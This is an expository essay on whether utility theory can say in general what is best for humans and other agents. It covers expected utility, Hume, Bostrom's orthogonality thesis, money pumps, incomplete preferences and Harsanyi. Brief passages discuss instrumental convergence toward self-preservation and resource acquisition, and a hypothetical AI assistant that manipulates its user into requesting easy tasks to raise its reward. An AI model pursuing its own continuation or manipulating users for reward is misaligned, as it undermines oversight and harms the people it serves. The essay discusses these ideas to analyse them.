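# Can utility theory say in general what is best for humans and for other agents?

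## Utility functions and the meanings of "best"

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. It is a central tool of decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and economists and philosophers apply it to people, animals, institutions and machines. The outcome with the highest number in one agent's function is best according to that agent's preferences, but another agent's function may rank the same outcome lowest. This raises the question of whether utility theory can identify what is best in general, for all humans or for agents of every kind.

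A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "this agent prefers X to Y" from "X is good", which makes no comparison, and from "X is better than Y", which need not be any particular agent's evaluation.

Theorists disagree about what the ranking is, though the mathematics of utility is the same on each view. Some economists identify the ranking with a pattern of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. If preferences are states of mind, a machine presumably has none, however orderly its behaviour. But functionalists define mental states by the roles they play and attribute preferences wherever the best explanation of behaviour needs them, so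 on their view a machine can have preferences.

### Ordinal and interval utility

If an agent can rank every option in a finite set and its rankings never run in a circle, the options form a line from worst to best, and any numbers that rise along the line will serve as a utility function. Such a function is ordinal, so 1, 2, 3 represents the ranking just as well as 1, 2, 900. The scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1, which means only that topaz scratches talc and not the reverse.

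Order alone is not enough once the agent is unsure what its acts will lead to. The usual rule for such cases is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry and unencumbered has utility 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has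 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The advice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes, which an ordinal function doesn't represent.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps between ranked options by asking about lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4.

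The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4, and each new number is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The ratios between gaps are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are conventions. So an option has utility only relative to other options, and calling one option "twice as good" as another has no meaning, because that would require a ratio scale, such as length, which has a natural zero. Two agents' scales also share no unit, which is the first difficulty in comparing utilities between agents.

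### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday measurement assumes that the agent values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences. The proof appeared in 1947, in the second edition of their 1944 book. The axioms apply to lotteries, including those whose prizes are other lotteries.

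- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or ranks them level.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.
- Independence: a preference between two prizes survives when the agent faces the same chance of some third thing alongside each of them.

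The fourth is the least obvious. In an example from *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), someone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer a 55% chance of an apple and a 45% chance of cholera to a 55% chance of an orange and a 45% chance of cholera. The chance of cholera is the same in both lotteries, so it should make no difference. Continuity implies that a person would accept some risk of death to gain $10. This can look too strong, but people do cross the street for a $10 bill, and crossing carries a small risk of death.

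The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If u is one such function, every other has the form a × u + b, where a is positive.

The proof works much like the holiday measurement. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between each intermediate outcome and some lottery over the worst and the best. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence implies that the agent does not mind if someone replaces each prize in a larger lottery with its matching lottery. The agent therefore treats every lottery as equivalent to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the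 worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery in which it is higher.

Whether agents must obey the axioms is disputed. The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but put almost no limits on what the agent can want, so a miser, a saint and a machine that collects bottle tops can all satisfy them.

### Three agents and one choice

Consider three agents that obey the axioms and want very different things.

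The first is a person who spends her money on two goods, each priced at 1 per unit. If she buys amounts x and y, her utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Her utility rises at the rate 1/x as she buys more of the first good and 1/y as she buys more of the second, so she gains by shifting money towards whichever good she has less of. She ends up splitting her money equally, so a sum m gives her a utility of 2 ln(m/2).

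The second makes paperclips at a cost of 0.01 each, and its utility is the number it makes. It values each additional clip exactly as much as the last, so an even chance of 20,000 clips or none is worth as much to it as a certain 10,000. Knowing only that it prefers more clips to fewer would not be enough to predict which gambles it would take.

The third is a milk-fetcher, which wants one quart of milk as soon as possible. The milk costs 3 units of money. Having more than that does not bring the milk any sooner, so any sum of 3 or more gives the milk-fetcher the same utility, say 1.

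Each agent starts with nothing and chooses between 110 units of money for certain and an even chance of 50 or 200.

| Agent | Utility of 110 for certain | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 ln 55 ≈ 8.01 | ½ (2 ln 25) + ½ (2 ln 100) ≈ 7.82 | The sure sum |
| Paperclip maker | 11,000 | ½ (5,000) + ½ (20,000) = 12,500 | The gamble |
| Milk-fetcher | 1 | 1 | Either |

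One theory yields three answers, and none of the agents has made a mistake. (The paperclip maker's large numbers do not show that it cares more than the person does. Dividing them all by a thousand would change none of its choices.)

The gamble is worth exactly 100 to the person, because a sure 100 gives her the same utility as the gamble, 2 ln 50, or about 7.82. It is worth 125 to the paperclip maker, which is the gamble's average payout. The two therefore disagree only when the sure sum is between 100 and 125. Both would take a sure 130, and both would choose the gamble over a sure 90. The milk-fetcher would reject a sure sum only if it were less than 3.

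The person's way of valuing money dates back to Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. His rule values two equally likely levels of wealth at the square root of their product. For 50 and 200, that gives √10,000 = 100, as above.

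Even two people with the same logarithmic function can need different advice if one is richer. Bernoulli's merchant Caius is waiting for a cargo that will be worth 10,000 rubles if it arrives, on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles. By Bernoulli's calculation, Caius should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and someone with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it to him. Bernoulli allowed exceptions to the logarithm, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs exactly 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The milk-fetcher is a simpler case of the same kind, because money matters to it only up to a threshold.

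### Three questions about what is best

Someone who asks what is best for an agent may want to know what the agent should choose, given its preferences, or what would make things go well for it. Or they may want to predict what the agent will do, assuming that it will do whatever is best.

Normative expected utility theory, an account of how agents should decide, addresses only the question about choice, and the answer depends on what the agent knows at the time. If the person takes the 110 and the gamble would have paid 200, she has missed the better outcome, but she did not choose badly. A bad choice can also turn out well. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. On the account that crazy88 takes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, the decision was irrational because the king had no good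 reason to expect to win, but it turned out to be right.

The "should" is also conditional on the agent's preferences. Some philosophers hold that what an agent ought to do depends on its desires, however mad they are, while others hold that it depends on what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives this disagreement as one reason to expect some difference between what an agent ought to do and what would be coherent for it to do.

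The question about the agent's good is easy to confuse with the one about choice, because the word "utility" has changed its meaning. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness. If utility is pleasure, and pleasure is what makes a life go well, then a utility function measures how well off its owner is. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure, and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Preference became the basic notion, and most decision theorists now use utility to represent it. (John Broome is an exception: he interprets utilities as measuring what is objectively better.)

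Such a ranking can include anything the agent cares about. Suppose the second of the person's two goods is food for a neighbour's children. Her utility function is still ln x + ln y, and she should still spend half her money on each. But the half she gives away probably does not do as much for her own well-being as the half she keeps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences concludes from such cases that it does not seem possible to tie preferences tightly to both choice and welfare, because people's choices also reflect their concern for others and their moral commitments.

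How an agent will actually behave is an empirical question. Economists have often used expected utility theory to describe or predict what people do, but its predictions are wrong for many real choices. For example, people let unrecoverable past effort influence what they do next. The person might gamble because she lost 90 units at the same table an hour ago, although that loss has no bearing on which option is better for her now. A paperclip maker might take the sure sum because its arithmetic is faulty.

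### Final and instrumental goals

None of the three agents wants money for its own sake. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as paperclips or milk. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. The value of an instrumental good depends on what the agent means to do with it. For example, wood may be worth more than bricks to someone who wants to light a fire, but less to someone who wants to build a shelter.

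Money is an instrumental goal for all three agents, though to different degrees. The paperclip maker can buy another 100 clips with each extra unit. The person can always use another unit, but each adds less utility than the one before. The milk-fetcher has no use for a fourth unit. Similar patterns may hold well beyond money. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes the thesis of instrumental convergence as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

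There are four main views on how much can be said in general about what is best.

1. Nothing follows about what is best for an agent until someone specifies its preferences, because utility theory only works out what those preferences imply.
2. Human beings share enough preferences to make some general advice possible for them, even if there is none that suits every agent.
3. Certain means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, although *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which finds some truth in a version of this claim about power, doubts that it predicts much without information about the agent's final goals.
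4. An agent's good is not fixed by its preferences, so that even a complete and coherent utility function may leave open what is good for the agent.

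## The view that nothing follows until the preferences are given

The case for this view predates utility theory and begins with David Hume's account of reason, which implies that reasoning cannot show that a person wants the wrong things.

### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason and passion cannot struggle against each other, though people often say they do and praise those in whom reason wins. His "passions" include desires as well as emotions, both quiet and violent.

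Hume thinks that we reason either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. Neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, and if he cared nothing about the debt, the total would not interest him. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Reason can show us how to get what we desire, but the impulse to act comes from the desire. Only a contrary impulse could hold the desire back, and since reason cannot produce one, it cannot oppose a desire either.

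Hume adds that a desire cannot be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a person's anger, like her thirst or her height, represents nothing. He therefore allows only two senses in which a passion is unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead the person to choose means that will not achieve her end. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious will stop wanting it when she learns that it is not. Even then, Hume says, the belief is unreasonable, not the desire. On his view, a preference that involves no false belief is never contrary to reason. This holds even for someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched, who chooses complete ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or who prefers what she admits is her lesser good to her greater good.

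The last example treats a person's own good as one more thing that she may or may not care about. Hume thinks this seems wrong because the love of life and kindness to children are passions that are usually calm, so people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he is right, the sense that any reasonable agent would want to stay alive comes from a passion that humans happen to share. Philosophers who hold that reason itself can supply ends reject the argument.

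Modern decision theorists usually require a little more of preferences than Hume did. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes "moderate Humeanism", the view that no preference is irrational on its own but that rationality requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms seem to state that requirement precisely.

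### Utility as a record of choice

Many economists reached a similar position by treating preferences as patterns of choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises this method, known as revealed preference. An observer infers a person's preferences from her choices, then represents them with numbers. If she always chooses tea over coffee, tea gets the higher number. On this reading, "tea is best for her" means only that she chooses it, so utility theory gives the economist no grounds for telling her that she should have chosen coffee.

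However, choices reveal preferences only to an observer who assumes something about how the two are connected. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, according to the rule

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c)).

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. If tea has a utility 1 higher than coffee and β is 1, the odds in favour of tea are e to 1, so she takes tea about 73% of the time. If coffee instead has a utility 1 higher than tea and β is −1, the utility difference and β have both changed sign, so their product is the same and the rule predicts the same choices. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she prefers tea and usually chooses it, or prefers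 coffee and usually fails to choose it.

Nobody seriously believes the second story, but we rule it out by assumption rather than observation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 finding that even favouring simpler models of human decision-making does not exclude the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. So we cannot tell from a record of choices alone what is best for someone, even if "best" means only "most preferred".

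### The orthogonality thesis and Gallow's proposition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to artificial agents in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. In Gallow's examples, an AI system, however intelligent, could want nothing more than to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Intelligence here, like reason for Hume, helps an agent find means but does not determine its ends.

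Still, Hume's claim is about what reason can criticise, while Bostrom's is about which minds are possible. Someone could think it deeply irrational to want only paperclips and still expect that an engineer could build a very capable machine that wanted nothing else. A possible goal may also be unlikely. Gallow points out that if people train a system for a particular task, it may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals. He also grants that an intelligent system might have no desires at all.

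Gallow proves that if the expected consequences of two acts differ, then infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational than the second, and infinitely many make the second more rational (Proposition 1).

An example with two outcomes shows why. A machine can repair itself tonight or leave itself alone. If it makes the repair, it has a 90% chance of still running tomorrow, and otherwise it has a 20% chance. Let x be the utility of running tomorrow and y the utility of having stopped. Then

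EU(repair) = 0.9x + 0.1y

EU(no repair) = 0.2x + 0.8y

and the first exceeds the second by 0.7 × (x − y). The machine should make the repair if x is greater than y, and should not if y is greater than x. Infinitely many pairs of numbers meet each condition. The probabilities affect how much is at stake, but they cannot make repair the better act for a machine that would rather stop.

In this example, the infinitely many pairs in which x is greater than y all represent the same preference, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are conventions. But with three or more outcomes, machines can differ in how they rank the outcomes and in the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Gallow's proof assigns one utility to a set of outcomes that the favoured act makes more likely and a lower utility to all the rest. Small changes to those utilities leave the same act ahead, so infinitely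 many different preferences favour each act. The proposition leaves open whether one act is the better choice for *more* of the possible preferences, which Gallow investigates separately.

### What holds for every utility function

Some advice holds whatever the agent's utility function is. Suppose someone must choose between two bets on a coin. The first pays 10 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second pays 9 and 3. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the first bet, because it pays more whichever way the coin lands. It doesn't matter whether the coin is fair, or whether her utility rises with money in a straight line or flattens out.

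More generally, if an agent prefers the outcome of one act to that of another in every possible state of the world, the first act has the higher expected utility. This assumes that the agent's choice does not affect which state the world is in. Without that assumption, a student could reason that she will either pass or fail, that she would rather not have revised in either case, and that she should therefore not revise.

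This rule applies to agents of every kind. It excludes acts that are worse given the agent's own preferences, so agents with different preferences may have to choose different acts. Someone who wants to be as poor as possible, for example, should take the second bet.

Gallow describes a case in which one act seems never to be better than all the alternatives, whatever the agent prefers. In a more familiar version, a diner can order any dessert on the menu or ask the waiter to pick one at random. The expected utility of the random dessert is an average of the desserts' utilities, and an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. So no utility function over desserts makes the random dessert better than every dessert she could order.

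But the diner may like surprises. If "cake as a surprise" is a different outcome from "cake that I ordered", the random choice can be best. Gallow proves that once outcomes include information about which act the agent chose, then for any act, infinitely many possible desires make it better than every alternative. The proof assigns one number to every outcome in which the agent performs the act and a lower number to every other outcome. Likewise, someone might prefer "9 from the second bet" to "10 from the first", and then the second bet is no longer worse for her in every state.

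### A utility function for any behaviour

Gallow's construction can represent any behaviour as maximising utility. Suppose a robot turns left, hits a wall and spins round until its battery dies. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, including everything the robot does, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the robot does exactly what it did and 0 to all the others. The robot has then achieved the highest possible utility. If chance affects what the robot meets, we can assign 1 to every history in which it reacts as programmed and 0 to the rest. Following the program then has an expected utility of 1, which no other behaviour can exceed.

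The function can't be used for advice or prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to question what follows from the claim that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Shah and others, note that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function. They conclude that we can learn little from expected utility theory alone about what goals AI systems will have or how they will pursue them. Stronger conclusions require further assumptions, such as limits on what the utility function can depend on.

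This is also a difficulty for moderate Humeans, who claim that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent. If every possible way of behaving is consistent under some description, that requirement rules nothing out.

### Broome on how finely to divide outcomes

John Broome developed this difficulty into an argument against Hume's followers in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In Mamou's reconstruction, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are circular, so they seem to violate transitivity.

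Maurice replies that staying at home is two different outcomes. If the alternative is Rome, it is a pleasant way to spend a week, but if the alternative is mountaineering, it is cowardly. With this distinction, he can rank the four outcomes consistently. From best to worst, they are staying at home rather than visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home rather than mountaineering.

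Maurice's excuse is plausible, but Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" Anyone whose preferences run in a circle can invent a similar excuse by treating each option as a new outcome whenever the alternative changes. No outcome then appears in more than one comparison, so their preferences don't violate transitivity, which only constrains comparisons that share an outcome.

Broome considers two ways to stop it. We could treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Either way, Maurice's defence works only if it is rational to care about looking like a coward. But that means individual preferences can be judged rational or irrational, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes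 that a moderate Humean must either accept any pattern of preferences or stop being a Humean.

Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position in 1996 by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or noticed but does not care which alternative he turns down, then his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should be able to say that he would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice.

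Mamou doubts that the test works. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she always prefers the mountains to home. She would like Rome too, but going there makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would fail Dreier's test, but her preferences seem no less reasonable than Maurice's. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description of the choice that captures everything the agent cares about, and that a separate theory is needed to judge whether the description is right.

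I think this is enough to save moderate Humeanism, though at some cost to the economists' version.

Whether Maurice is consistent now depends on whether he minds looking like a coward. If he does not, his excuse is false and his preferences are circular. But someone who has only a record of his choices cannot check the excuse, and so cannot show that he is inconsistent.

### A money pump

Even if some preferences are inconsistent, that alone doesn't explain why an agent should avoid them. A coherence argument tries to show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will accept avoidable losses. The best-known kind is the money pump.

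In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank seems worth the slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is large. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

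| Exchange | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more in salary | $20 |
| C for B | A higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | A higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

She is back where she started but $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to repeat the cycle. No utility function over the contracts fits her preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

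A candidate who knows which exchanges she will be offered can avoid this loss. She can see that if she exchanges C for B, she will then exchange B for A and end up with her original contract and less money. She prefers C to that outcome, so she stops after the first exchange.

Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that works on people with foresight. To use it, the dean would first offer to let the candidate keep A for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he offers her B in place of A for nothing, and if she refuses that, he offers her C on the same terms. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and A minus $20, and she pays as long as she prefers A to B by more than $20. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by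 refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, and preferences that small payments do not change, Gustafsson can raise the loss to more than $1,000,000.

Whether a money pump works also depends on how we distinguish outcomes. Gustafsson considers the objection that the agent might see "A minus $20 when I could have kept A" as worse than "A minus $20", and refuse to pay. Even the candidate who hands over $60 maximises a utility function that gives 1 to handing over $60 in that way. She has lost something only if she cares about her job and her money and doesn't particularly want to go through that series of exchanges.

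### Incomplete preferences

Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that an agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available one. They conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such mistakes and so will act like expected utility maximisers.

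In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects expected utility to the four axioms, but it does not concern losses or exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem, a result about policies for acting on observations, does connect expected utility to avoiding worse policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments, not theorems, and they need assumptions that may be false.

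Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to either would make her prefer it, just as she would prefer one of two pots of $10 if it had an extra dollar. But she may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

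No utility function can represent a gap like hers, in which she prefers neither the egg nor the album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If the two had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher utility than the album, and she would prefer it. If they had different utilities, she would prefer one of them even without the dollar.

In the money pump against such preferences, the agent starts with the egg. She exchanges it for the album, which she doesn't think is worse, and then exchanges the album for the egg minus a dollar, which she doesn't think is worse than the album. She ends up with something worse than she started with. But unlike the candidate in the dean's office, she didn't prefer what she got in either exchange to what she gave up. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg,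 she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

Thornley argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up an option only if a later option is no worse. Suppose the policy then made the agent reject one option because it was worse than the egg, and take a second option that was worse than the first. By transitivity, the second option would also be worse than the egg, so the policy would not have allowed it.

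The policy would also protect the candidate with circular preferences, but to keep contract A without paying anything, she would have to turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it. So Thornley's argument gives no comparable defence of circular preferences.

Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options that are still open, which rules out Thornley's policy. Suppose two people own the same album, one having traded an egg for it and the other having inherited it, and both are offered an egg minus a dollar in exchange. On Gustafsson's principle, either both may accept or neither may, but Thornley's policy allows only the heir to accept. Gustafsson thinks that attempts to escape money pumps by sticking to plans have problems once they are spelled out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead take the success of such policies as a reason to doubt the principle.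 The dispute may matter less than it seems for predicting what artificial agents will do, because an agent needs only a memory of past offers to follow the policy, whether or not doing so is rational.

Another reply is that an agent with a memory and gaps in her preferences behaves just like an agent with complete preferences. Someone who gives up the egg for the album, and then refuses the egg minus a dollar, does act as if the album were worth at least as much to her as the egg. But if she had started with the album, she might have traded it for the egg minus a dollar. No utility function over her possessions can fit both cases and also her preference for the egg over the egg minus a dollar. To fit both cases, it would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the album, so it would rank the egg minus a dollar at least as high as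 the egg.

Narrower coherence theorems are possible. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and an agent that values only the state at some final time. Restricting values to the final state rules out the utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does, unless the final state records what the agent did. But this restriction is an assumption about what the agent values, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that cares about how it reaches that state.

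Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness. They require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. The owner of the egg and the album could do that by deciding that the album is worth slightly more than the egg, but she does not have to.

Practical reasons might also keep a capable agent from maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara (2022), who shows that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute the choices that the axioms require. They also cite Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. An agent that seldom meets anyone like the dean gains little from removing every inconsistency. Laibson and Yariv (2007)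 argue that competitive markets drive out traders who try to run money pumps.

Incomplete preferences may even be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that is rewarded for carrying out its user's instructions and tries to maximise its total reward across all of them. If the reward is 10 for an easy task and 2 for a hard one, the assistant has a reason to manipulate the user into asking for easy tasks. They suggest giving such systems preferences that are complete within each task but not between tasks. The assistant would then rank the ways of doing a hard task without preferring to do an easy one instead.

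If capable agents can have gaps in their preferences, specifying an agent's preferences may not settle what is best for it. Even if the woman with the egg and the album tells us all her preferences, there will be no best choice between the two, and she can reasonably take either.

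## The view that humans share enough preferences for general advice

Even if what is best for an agent depends on its preferences, agents with similar preferences can use the same advice. A doctor who recommends the more effective of two drugs seldom asks about the patient's goals, because nearly all patients want to recover. Some economists and evolutionary psychologists have argued that humans share many preferences besides this one. If they are right, general advice for humans is possible even though no advice suits every agent.

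### Harsanyi on informed preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in her choices and in what she says, from her informed preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, and drug B would do nothing for him. Ron prefers B because he believes it is the best treatment, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks that ethics and welfare economics should define a person's utility by informed preferences, so A is better for Ron by Ron's own standards.

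This gives an adviser grounds for telling people that they have chosen badly, which a record of their choices cannot provide. Like Hume, Harsanyi thinks that once the facts are settled, our psychological drives rather than reason determine what we want.

People who know the facts do not always make the same choice. A drug addict may conclude after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug and still be unable to resist it. Harsanyi treats the considered judgement as the addict's real preference, especially if the addict seeks medical help. But a patient dying of a painful cancer may judge, just as carefully, that she should keep taking an addictive painkiller. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment.

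Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Harsanyi suggests inferring it either from what the person already prefers in matters she understands or from what other well-informed people prefer. If most people who know about some benefit value it highly, someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if she knew more. Harsanyi makes an exception for people who cannot take full advantage of the benefit, such as those who find it very hard to keep friends.

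Inferring one person's preferences from those of others works only if people are alike. Harsanyi thinks people have much the same basic desires, although the intensity varies. His list of these desires, which expands one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, includes comfort and security, good health, control over one's own life, suitable work, love and friendship, children, knowledge, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments. He presents this similarity as an empirical fact but cites no survey to support it.

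Harsanyi does not conclude that people have the same preferences. A desire is a favourable attitude to one thing and does not settle how that thing ranks against others. Two people who both want a good job and a happy family may want different jobs and divide their time differently between work and home. More information would not remove all such differences. Correct information is the same for everyone, so any difference between two people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes. Harsanyi thinks innate differences in attitude are probably small, but experience and social influence can produce large ones.

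Harsanyi's account also limits how far the list applies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had argued that friendship and the other items are "substantive goods", which people want because they understand that these things are good for them. Harsanyi thought this did not explain why they are good. In his view, friendship is good for humans because it satisfies desires that they share because of their common nature and biological needs. Solitary creatures that could not enjoy each other's company might understand that allies are useful, but friendship would have no value to them for its own sake. Scientific and historical research would likewise have no intrinsic value for creatures without curiosity.

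### Stigler and Becker on common tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, suggested that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Their title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. People usually take this to mean that a discussion has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker suggested instead that nobody argues about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone.

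People obviously buy different things. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that goods from a shop do not enter the utility function directly. A household combines them with its own time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as music appreciation, and its utility depends on those:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is a commodity produced from market goods, time, skill and other inputs.

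Two households with the same function U can therefore behave differently if a commodity costs one of them more to produce.

For example, suppose two people each have ten free hours a week, which they divide between music and other pursuits. Both have the utility function √M + √Z, where M is the amount of music appreciation they produce and Z is the number of hours they spend on other things. A novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, and someone who has listened for years gets four. The novice does best to spend five hours on music, which gives her 5 units, and the experienced listener does best to spend eight, which gives him 32. They differ only in skill, though an onlooker would probably say that he is fonder of music. If the novice keeps listening and acquires the same skill, she too will spend eight hours on music, and her tastes will seem to have changed.

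Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by the reverse process. Each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as a result, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria from it.

Even if they are right about tastes, the same purchases will not suit everyone. The novice and the experienced listener have the same utility function but should spend their week differently, just as Bernoulli's merchants needed different advice about insurance because one was richer. An adviser would have to know people's skills, wages and circumstances.

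Stigler and Becker say that their thesis, that people's tastes are the same, cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it explains behaviour. They would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

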